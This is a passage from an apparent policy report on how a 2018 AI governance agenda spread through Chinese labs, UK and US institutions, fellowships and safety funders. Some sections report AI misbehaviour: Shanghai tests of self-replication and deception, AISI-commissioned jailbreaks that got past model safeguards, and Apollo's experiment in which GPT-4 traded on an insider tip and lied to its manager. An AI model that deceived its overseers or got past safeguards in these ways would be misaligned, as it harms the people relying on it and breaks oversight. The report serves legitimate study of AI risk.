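No model reached a red line. The table shows the results by area from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and from version 1.5, in which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models.

| Risk area | Results for 18 models, July 2025 | Update, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 harder attack scenarios; models still failed tasks that need long planning |
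| AI research outside human control | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents could pick up unsafe habits as they added memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test in which agents face repeated threats of termination |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Training on data that was 1–5% flawed was enough to cause wider dishonesty |
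| Persuasion | Most yellow | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
| Biology and chemistry | Could not rule out yellow for most | No update |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No update |

The result for biology and chemistry is the most worrying of the seven. The laboratory acknowledged that it needed to study the threat in more detail before it could say more, but its next version left the area out. In the update, a new training method reduced by up to 62% how far models could be talked out of their opinions. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

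The British and American tests of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, showed that the reassuring cyber result had gone out of date in about a year. The laboratory also set its own lines and has no power to stop a company from crossing them.

Even so, Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest among the Chinese institutions to fully supporting work on measuring dangerous capabilities. It publishes this work through a named group, AI45Lab, and the 2026 update has 21 authors. The framework had reached version 2.0 by November 2026. The government backs the laboratory, but that doesn't establish how long this programme will be funded.

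### Concordia AI and models that nobody can recall

Concordia AI connects Chinese and foreign researchers and writes about safety work in China for both. Its chief executive is Brian Tse, whom Dafoe thanked in the 2018 agenda. At CnAISDA's launch, Yao cited Concordia's reports to show how much safety research in China had grown.

In November 2026 Concordia and Z.ai published guidance on managing the risks of open-weight models, which matters especially in China because most of the leading developers there release their model weights. Safety policies usually rely on a company being able to monitor users, block some of them or withdraw a model, and none of this works once anyone can download the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing what a skilled attacker could get out of a model after retraining it, because a small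 number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. It also recommends a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open models than in closed ones. The most durable defence it identifies is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never had.

They add a fourth consideration to Shanghai's three, which is how well society can withstand the harm. A model too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable once hospitals and power companies have better defences.

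Some of this advice is convenient for a company that publishes weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to compare a new model with what is already available and to take fewer precautions if it is well behind the frontier. A Chinese developer could often point to a stronger American model, although that model will usually have safeguards that an attacker can't remove. They acknowledge part of the problem, warning that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because open weights would be very useful to anyone who wanted to set loose an agent that no company could switch off.

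The guidance does describe one case in which a company accepted a delay for the sake of safety. Citing dual-use risks, Z.ai first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote the guidance, so this is a favourable account of its own conduct. But outsiders can check a delay more easily than a promise, and a staged-release policy requires this kind of delay.

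### Borrowed ideas, domestic worries and diplomacy

This activity may have arisen because Chinese experts borrowed the questions from abroad, because the government had its own security worries, or because the government wanted to take part in international discussions. Each explanation is plausible and accounts for some of the evidence.

The borrowing of ideas is unusually well documented. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, with Yao as one of the main organisers, have brought together Chinese and Western scientists. Their joint statements warned of catastrophic risks and called for cooperation. Experts at a Chinese state laboratory later quoted one of these statements and a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in a commentary on TC260's framework. Concordia points out that such ideas were reaching people who had not attended the dialogues. Unofficial talks on AI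 and national security began even earlier. In Brookings' 2026 podcast *From Geneva*, an American participant drew on seven years of these talks.

Chinese institutions also adopted foreign methods and vocabulary. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran some of its tests with Inspect, AISI's free software. In its bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Tsinghua's CISS noted that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI, then constructed one from general uses of the term. If Chinese scholars had developed the concept independently, they would probably have defined it by then. All this is good evidence of foreign influence, but most of it points to Hinton, the scientists' dialogues and company policies, and very little to the 2018 agenda.

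Domestic concerns are just as well documented, and some are older. In 2021 a committee under the science ministry declared that AI must always remain under human control. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. In April 2025 China's top leaders discussed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies.

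But their idea of safety is much broader than Dafoe's. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and for the party it includes control of information. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with hostile forces using synthetic media to stir up unrest, according to SCSP (2026), *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. SCSP thinks the people who worry about frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. It also asks whose control Chinese leaders mean when they say AI must stay under human control. Domestic worries explain why officials are willing to listen to the scientists, but they don't explain why a laboratory in Shanghai tests whether models can copy themselves.

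Diplomacy explains why CnAISDA was founded better than it explains why its members took up frontier AI safety. The association began at a foreign summit, soon after other countries had formed a network without China. Its website was only in English, and its stated role was to represent China. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. Even TC260's domestic framework has a diplomatic side, because the committee wrote it partly to implement President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative (SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024)).

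But diplomacy was probably not the only purpose, since it would hardly have required long technical reports or dozens of standards. The association's founders had also been warning about extreme risks for years, and they may have used the government's diplomatic ambitions to get support for work they already wanted to do. CnAISDA has also not become China's main channel on AI. When the US and China discussed AI in September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The scientists in CnAISDA may be needed to decide what counts as an incident, but they have no formal authority to negotiate.

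They have little authority at home either, although the Chinese state, unlike AISI, can block a model's release. Developers of large language models must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before offering a chatbot to the public. The assessment rules focus mainly on politically sensitive content. If the CAC added Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests to the assessment, a bad result could stop a model from reaching Chinese users.

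## How far did people carry the agenda with them?

In the first footnote of the 2018 agenda, Dafoe thanks 39 people for comments, conversations and related work, including Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. If people carried the agenda's questions into institutions, these 39 are the most likely to have done so, because they discussed the questions with Dafoe while he was writing them.

### Where the 39 went

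Biographies, staff lists and press reports show where 19 of the 39 worked after August 2018. The table counts each person once, by their latest recorded post. Many entries come from GovAI's *Team* page, which lists staff, affiliates and directors. The entries marked 2023 rely on the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), and some of those people may have moved since.

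| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | 2 | Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung (AISI) |
| Think tank or similar organisation | 4 | Ben Garfinkel (GovAI), Cullen O'Keefe (LawAI), Brian Tse (Concordia AI), Remco Zwetsloot (Horizon Institute, 2023) |
| University | 10 | Helen Toner, Carrick Flynn, Roxanne Heston (CSET); Robert Trager, Toby Ord (Oxford Martin initiative); Nick Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt (FHI, until 2024 and 2021); Duncan Snidal (Oxford, 2019); Baobao Zhang (Syracuse); Richard Danzig (Johns Hopkins) |
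| AI company | 1 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic, 2023) |
| Funder | 2 | Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (Open Philanthropy, 2023) |

The count leaves out 20 people, including the investor Jaan Tallinn. The figure for AI companies is almost certainly too low, since the missing 20 include machine-learning researchers such as Chris Olah and Jan Leike, whom companies compete hard to hire. People who stayed in touch with GovAI are also more likely to appear on its page. The table omits earlier jobs, such as those Leung and Zwetsloot held at OpenAI after their doctorates. Dafoe, who is now a senior director at Google DeepMind, isn't one of the 39.

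Even in this partial count, ten of the 19 people have funded or helped to lead an organisation in the field. Garfinkel runs GovAI, Toner is CSET's interim executive director, Trager co-directs the Oxford Martin initiative, and O'Keefe directs research at LawAI. Irving became a research director at AISI. Muehlhauser was Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance, and Karnofsky had been its chief executive. The other three are Tse, Leung and Zwetsloot.

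The careers of the people Dafoe thanked do not show that the agenda spread through them. They already cared about the subject, and most of those who contributed substantially to the text were affiliated with his programme. Anyone founding an AI governance organisation around 2019 also had to recruit from only a few dozen people, many of whom Dafoe had talked to. The same people would probably have ended up in the same jobs if he had never written the agenda.

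Open Philanthropy could also have influenced the agenda. Its staff members Muehlhauser and Karnofsky are among the 13 people Dafoe singles out for special thanks, so they helped to shape the agenda before anyone could use it to apply for the funder's money. If a later grant matches one of the agenda's questions, that may simply reflect interests Open Philanthropy already had.

CAISI measures dangerous capabilities and compares countries, both of which Dafoe had asked for, but none of the 19 people on the list is on record as working there. This suggests an institution could take up the work without them. Tse is more likely to have carried the agenda, since Concordia helped Shanghai AI Laboratory write its risk framework, and few other people had close contact with both Dafoe's circle and a Chinese state-backed laboratory. But the laboratory's researchers could also have found most of the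 framework's ideas in the published policies of Western companies.

### Jade Leung

Leung is the clearest case of someone moving from the circle around the agenda into government. She was GovAI's first head of research and partnerships while finishing a doctorate at Oxford. According to UKTN (2025), she joined OpenAI in 2021 as an adviser on governance and policy, became its governance lead, and moved to the British government in October 2023. By May 2024 she was AISI's chief technology officer. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that in August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, dividing her time between Downing Street and AISI.

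Jade Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. It also credits her with a leading role in establishing AISI and with helping to build its "programme of work", so she was unusually well placed to put the early questions into a government programme.

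Leung's early questions are unusually easy to identify because she wrote a thesis about them, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). She studied whether there is a pattern to the politics of what she called strategic general purpose technologies, which can be worth a great deal to the economy and also affect national security. Her model has three actors (the state, firms and researchers), each with its own goals, resources and constraints. The technology passes through three phases: emergence, commercialisation and a fight among the actors over who controls it.

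She tested the model on the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In these cases, the state and firms both invested in the technology early, and the state came to depend on firms for the best products. As the technology matured, the state tried to stop firms and researchers from spreading knowledge, talent and products to its adversaries. For AI, she predicted that firms would face more legislation and more pressure to serve national defence, that the state would take more control through tools such as export controls, and that researchers would lose political influence.

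The predictions about the state look right so far. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, which roughly fits her model of what a state does with a maturing technology. The prediction about researchers is harder to judge. Researchers rarely make law themselves, but AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, who read their warning aloud to MPs.

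A second project covered almost the same question for one country. Slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published list a study by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung, O'Keefe and Dafoe of the ways the US government can influence AI companies.

Hardly any of this appears in the programme of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its 2025 agenda is about what models can do and how to make them safer, and none of its six risk domains covers the balance of power between states, firms and researchers. AISI studies cyberattacks and biology, which resemble two of the thesis's cases, but Leung studied the politics of those technologies, while AISI tests whether a model helps people misuse them.

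Her old questions are more visible in how AISI operates. It depends on firms for access to the technology, as her model would predict, and tries to be useful enough to them that they keep cooperating. Her years of work on the bargaining between governments and technology companies would have prepared her well to set up such an arrangement. This influence is plausible and fits Dafoe's guess that most of the value of governance research lies in the people it trains, but it is nearly impossible to verify.

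Her work that matches AISI's research came later. GovAI's *Jade Leung* features two papers she co-wrote in 2023, one on regulating frontier AI and one on evaluating models for extreme risks. The second is very close to what AISI does. But she wrote both while at OpenAI, five years after Dafoe's agenda, when several companies and non-profits were already running such tests. The taskforce had also committed to evaluations by September 2023, a month before she arrived. She probably had a lot of say in which tests it built and who built them, but much less in the decision to test models at all.

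Several of AISI's other leaders came from outside this circle. Its founding director, Ollie Ilott, had worked on Brexit and Covid strategy as a civil servant, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*.

### The Horizon fellowship

Leung reached government through a doctorate and two well-placed jobs. Fellowships are meant to make the move possible for people without her connections. GovAI offered five fellowship places in 2019 and now has more than 100 people a year in its full-time programme. GovAI alumni have worked at AISI, the EU AI Office and several US departments.

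The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Zwetsloot co-founded, runs the best-known programme in Washington. He got the idea while helping to hire staff at CSET. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that people with excellent technical knowledge kept applying, but they had no policy experience and were risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He looked for programmes that could train the technical applicants and found very few.

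Horizon first gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy gets made. They then talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If a fellow and an office choose each other, the fellow works there full-time for one or two years and Horizon pays the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay people who work in government in this way. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted the pay to stay well below what companies offer, to avoid attracting people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

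The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows full-time since 2022, according to its early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. By July, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) put the community of fellows and alumni at over 100. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives a figure of more than 150, but this includes everyone who moved into technology policy through any of Horizon's programmes, not only fellows.

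Horizon's numbers are large for such a young organisation. TechCongress, an older fellowship that sends technologists to Congress, reports 130 placements in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). About 35 of those fellows, a little over a quarter, became permanent congressional staff. The equivalent figure for Horizon would be a better measure of its lasting effect than its number of placements, because an office whose fellow leaves after a year has to find its expertise somewhere else.

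### Who paid, and whether it mattered

In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon, which it had "effectively created" with almost $3 million. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that work on advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

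Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the fellows' presence would pull Congress towards speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. The funder's ties to the industry made the arrangement look worse, because Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board and Karnofsky was married to its president.

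Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk and didn't direct anyone to a particular office. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Both pointed out that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress too. Levine also rejected the argument about licensing, saying that rules for the most powerful models would apply to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, not to smaller developers.

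Levine and Raji could both be right about licensing. A rule that covers only frontier models costs a start-up nothing while the start-up builds smaller models. But once it tries to catch up with the leaders, it has to pay for the same compliance work as they do, with much less revenue.

The evidence only partly supports the claim about screening. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy described the programme as open to applicants who shared its concern about global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview, which is far from a loyalty test. Still, a fellowship that advertises an interest in catastrophic risk will attract people who share that interest, even if nobody asks about it at interview.

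The fellows did more varied work than the criticism suggests. One helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Others worked on auditing AI tools for fairness and on technology infrastructure in Africa. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* gave examples that better supported the criticism. A fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes a partisan motive unlikely.

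None of this shows that a fellow changed a law. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow had worked on licensing, and the office of Senator Jim Banks didn't answer a similar question about a bill on chip exports. Elected politicians and their senior aides still decided what went into the bills. Fellows are more likely to influence which problems overworked staff notice and whose papers they read. Skaggs's remedy suits that kind of influence and would have taken little effort, since Horizon already listed its fellows and their offices on its website. Adding the main funders to each entry would have met most of his objection. Stretton's rule would go much further. Because Open Philanthropy is interested in nearly all of AI policy, the rule would leave its fellows with very little to do.

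### Moving between governments and companies

Fellows mostly move towards government, but the argument in Britain in September 2026 was about Matt Clifford, who moved the other way. He had written the government's AI action plan, helped to set up the taskforce that became AISI, and advised the Prime Minister on AI before Leung took over. He had interviewed her about her thesis for more than two hours on a podcast, *Jade Leung* (2021), and called her appointment a "major upgrade". At the start of September he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to remain chair of ARIA.

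In a letter to the AI minister, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, how it would stop Clifford from passing on commercially valuable information, and whether it could imagine any conflict too serious to manage through recusal (stepping out of the room for certain decisions).

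The government had reviewed the arrangement. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the business department had agreed that Clifford would recuse himself wherever a conflict could arise. ARIA also buys Anthropic's technology, and both organisations said he had no part in those dealings. The arrangement lasted five days before Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he didn't want his new role to become a distraction. The minister asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

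A second committee wrote to the business secretary the same day. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked the government to publish its assessments and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies. There are other cases. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister, has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI.

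The main argument for letting people move freely is that government needs their expertise. Britain could build AISI only by hiring people from companies and universities. If a job in industry disqualified people from government, AISI would have lost Leung. CAISI lost Collin Burns in much this way, apparently because he had worked at Anthropic. Former employees also don't always favour their old company. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some are quite critical because of what they saw there.

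The argument about conflicts of interest is strongest for people leaving government. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, pointed out that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. A former official knows which demands ministers would drop and which they would fight for. AISI has a less obvious problem, because its staff judge models made by companies that could one day offer them much better pay. Even a tester who isn't corrupt might soften a report slightly for a likely future employer.

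Holding both jobs at once is much harder to defend than moving from one to the other. Recusal works if conflicts are rare, but much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, so its chair would have had to step aside from a large part of the work or take part despite the conflict. Britain could ban such overlaps without losing many experts, because very few people need to hold two such posts at once. A long compulsory gap between government and industry would protect the state's secrets, but it would lose more experts. AISI recruits people who accept lower pay for a few years, and many of them would turn the job down if they couldn't return to their field afterwards.

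## What did grants and contracts steer?

The people who brought questions into institutions could work on them only because someone paid their salaries. The funder's influence over the research depends a good deal on the form of the payment.

### Four kinds of money

The donor of an unrestricted gift chooses an organisation and lets it decide how to spend the money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, $25.6 million in general support over three years. The figure comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors updated in November 2026. BlueDot can rewrite its courses without asking anyone, but it has a reason to keep its funder happy because it will presumably want another gift when this one runs out. The gifts to RAND's president came with similar freedom.

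A project grant pays for work that the funder and the researchers have agreed on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's £4.25 million grant, for example, is for technical AI governance, but the researchers still decide which papers to write.

In an open call for proposals, the funder chooses the subjects and the winners, while applicants devise the projects. The AI Safety Fund, set up by an association of leading AI companies, asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Eleven grantees shared more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for example, proposed to build monitors for AI agents that might be "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals of their own.

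A contract with a brief gives the recipient the least choice, because the payer sets both the question and the deadline. In December 2025 the British government awarded RAND Europe a six-month contract worth £348,959 to develop ways of identifying and monitoring the risks of using advanced AI in critical national infrastructure, according to the government's contracts register (Contracts Finder, 2026).

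### How concentrated private funding has been

Manifund's estimates cover all of AI safety, of which AI governance is only a part, but they still give a fair idea of who has the money.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share of 2025 total | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | 6% | $64m |
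| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | 3% | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 2% | $20m |
| Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund | $7m | 1% | $12m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m |
| Four other funders | Little or no recorded giving | – | $166m |

Coefficient's figure for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, its share would be about 67%. On the 2026 forecasts, its share would fall to about 54%, and probably lower because the $1 billion also covers risks other than AI. Among governance centres, CSET and GovAI have both depended heavily on Coefficient.

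Some funders also share donors, so the money is less independent than the number of funders makes it look. The investor Jaan Tallinn used to be SFF's only funder. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, joined him and gave $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in SFF's main round, or 46%. Both men also put money into Lightcone Commons, a fund announced that July.

But SFF relies on part-time evaluators, twelve of them in 2026, so Moskovitz didn't choose its grants the way Coefficient's staff choose theirs. The evaluators' decisions can surprise the people running the round. SFF had expected Freedom, one of its three tracks, to distribute $2–4 million, but it ended up with $31.22 million.

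SFF made 88 grants in 2025, and 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tallinn publishes his own policy priorities, which include certifying data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. They are fairly detailed for a donor, and applicants can read them before deciding what to propose.

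Longview mostly advises other wealthy donors. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, lists governance as its only named AI programme. Astralis, another funder, supports LawAI's European team and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. These organisations could be an alternative for governance researchers whom Coefficient turns down, although most of the funders' growth is very recent.

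Coefficient Giving agrees that the concentration is a problem. Its staff wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that they hoped other donors would "correct our blind spots", and admitted that they had been slow to expand funding for technical safety research. They also explained that Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of their grants, sometimes declines projects they think are outstanding. For instance, some conservative groups working on AI policy may not be a good fit for it.

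Policy groups have their own reasons to want donors besides Good Ventures. A group that lobbies in Brussels is more credible with European money, and many grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any single source. A group that has reached that limit can take more from Good Ventures only if it also raises more elsewhere, so its growth depends on smaller funders even when Good Ventures would pay for everything.

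Coefficient's staff estimated that they could typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. They were asking for money, so the estimate may be generous, and part of the difference reflects the advantage of having varied donors. Still, it suggests that good projects are underfunded when one foundation doesn't want to fund them.

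The public records have large gaps. Coefficient's database omits a $160 million grant to Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the non-profit Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. By 1 November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the grants it described in June as nearly final. Manifund could itemise only 9% of what it thinks the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given. Manifund's list also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety and policy research, so the shares cover only donor funding.

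### What the taskforce asked of its partners

The British taskforce that became AISI had 11 partner organisations by 30 October 2023. It published only a sentence or two about most of their tasks.

| Partner | Task |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR), with Redwood Research and RAND | Assess risks just beyond the current frontier |
| Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm | Study the risks frontier AI poses to cybersecurity |
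| Collective Intelligence Project | Develop tests of models' effects on society |
| Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | Connect the taskforce with the wider scientific community |
| Advai, a British AI firm | Look for vulnerabilities in frontier AI systems |
| Faculty, an applied AI company | Find out how much language models help a novice "bad actor", and whether future systems will help more |
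| Gryphon Scientific, a life sciences consultancy | Find out whether language models could speed up the life sciences |
| Apollo Research | Study the possible loss of human control over AI |
| OpenMined, a non-profit | Build technical infrastructure for safety research across governments and research groups |

The word "partner" covered several arrangements. A government notice reprinted in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (Dean, 2023) describes the work by Advai, Faculty and Gryphon as contract work. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which said only that it would be "engaging with" Redwood and RAND.

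In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute published some results from its commissioned work with Faculty (AI Safety Institute, 2024). They tried to get past language models' safeguards by basic prompting, by retraining the models, and by more elaborate jailbreaks. Basic prompting immediately got help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. The more elaborate jailbreaks took a couple of hours and would be within reach of people with little skill. Sometimes the safeguards didn't respond to a harmful request at all.

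These results show that a novice could get a model to cooperate, but not how much the novice would gain, which was the question in Faculty's brief. For cyberattacks, the institute addressed that question with Trail of Bits, whose experts divided an attack into tasks and compared a model's performance on each with an expert's. They concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. But they relied on expert judgement and didn't test any novices working without a model, so they couldn't measure the difference a model made.

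The government kept paying for work on both problems. In January 2024 it gave Faculty another £1,054,475, without a competition, for three months of research that included jailbreaking, disguised biological data and targeted phishing emails (Contracts Finder, 2024). A year later RAND Europe won £692,955 to run experiments on how much AI helps people of different abilities carry out cyberattacks, using attack scenarios chosen by AISI (Contracts Finder, 2025). Work on the novice question continued because the government still wanted an answer, and three contractors had now studied versions of it.

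With Apollo, the influence probably went the other way. Apollo's researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader for a fictional company close to bankruptcy. They told it that insider trading was illegal, then had a "colleague" pass on a tip about a merger. The model used the tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* reports that members of the taskforce presented the experiment at the Bletchley summit. The institute later cautioned that a single example couldn't show how likely such behaviour was in real use.

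Apollo already specialised in looking for this sort of deception. METR's summit demonstration of an AI agent attempting a phishing attack also drew on work METR had published. The taskforce had eight weeks between its first progress report and the summit, so it made sense to use questions that specialists were already studying. The taskforce gave those questions an audience of policymakers that the specialists would have struggled to assemble themselves.

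AISI's later contracts mostly bought more testing:

- FutureHouse, a research company in San Francisco, received £235,084 for biology evaluations. The government held no competition because it thought no one else could do the work, according to Find a Tender (2024).
- AISI spent £2.3 million on a contract to run a fund for outside evaluations, which Contracts Finder (2025) describes as a way to "massively increase" its supply of tests.
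- Rethink Priorities UK won a £5 million contract for research and tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.
- Frontier Economics has a £3 million contract that runs until January 2027. AISI defines the projects as its needs emerge, as Contracts Finder (2025) sets out, so the contract reserves the firm's time before anyone has settled the questions.

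### AISI gives grants

AISI also funds outside research through open calls. Its first scheme, worth up to £8.5 million, dates from the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly. AISI chose 20 projects on how AI affects society and infrastructure. One examined whether AI can work out where a photograph was taken, which threatens privacy. Another dealt with AI agents in telecoms networks. Yali Du of King's College London proposed to evaluate how groups of AI agents cooperate, according to AISI's list of projects. Her topic is close to the "cooperative AI" problems that Dafoe and his co-authors described in 2020, and AISI might never have thought to commission it by contract.

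In March 2025 AISI launched the £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. AISI sought work on preventing misuse, protecting systems such as finance and energy, and keeping autonomous AI under human oversight, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Researchers could propose other topics, but AISI said it particularly welcomed proposals on its own priorities.

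AISI helped shape these projects, even though it solicited them through an open call. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, shortlisted applicants revised their proposals with a member of its staff before receiving funding. The institute usually paid grant recipients monthly in arrears, after they reported on agreed milestones. It also wanted to fund research that would not happen otherwise, so part of its purpose was to change what people worked on.

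The Alignment Project, also launched in 2025, is much larger. It awarded over £27 million to some 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The call's two main questions were how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded about one in thirteen. It reported that the winners included mathematicians and economists as well as specialists in the theory of machine learning. The programme seems to have attracted researchers from fields that had done little work on alignment, which a contract with a known supplier probably would not have done. AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it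 expected to offer other academic grants.

### Did the funders set the priorities?

Most of the evidence that grants and contracts steered research concerns which researchers get funded. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research, not through applications. Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests. A researcher with an unfashionable question can still apply to SFF, Manifund or one of the smaller funds, but these funders have far less money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a successor that started with about $1 million replaced it.

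Many grantees can fairly say that they chose their own questions, but funders can still shape a field by choosing which existing agendas to support. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, secured over $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient, SFF and CSET. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it called the money a vote of confidence in its research agenda, which suggests that it had the agenda first. Rejected proposals would show how strongly funders' choices shape the field, but funders rarely publish them.

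The reply also works less well for Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026. The programme invites people to found AI safety organisations and lists the initiatives Coefficient would like to fund, with $200,000 to more than $200 million available for each organisation. This is close to a research agenda with a budget, and founders who choose from the list can hardly say that the idea was theirs.

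Even so, a large donor doesn't decide everything. GovAI had fairly secure funding from Open Philanthropy but still moved towards the questions policymakers were asking. Its staff wanted their work to be useful to governments, and they would probably have done much the same with another donor.

Governments now pay for much of the testing of frontier models, but for much less of the other research. AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about a fifth of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Governments have also sometimes funded research that private funders supported first. Coefficient funded Redwood's early research on keeping AI under control even if it tries to subvert the safeguards, and AISI now does this kind of research too. Coefficient made this connection in a list of its own successes, but Redwood was one of the taskforce's first partners. AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment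 Project, is also partly privately funded. Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds support it, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, for research on controlling systems like its own.

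## Which agenda items never found an institutional home?

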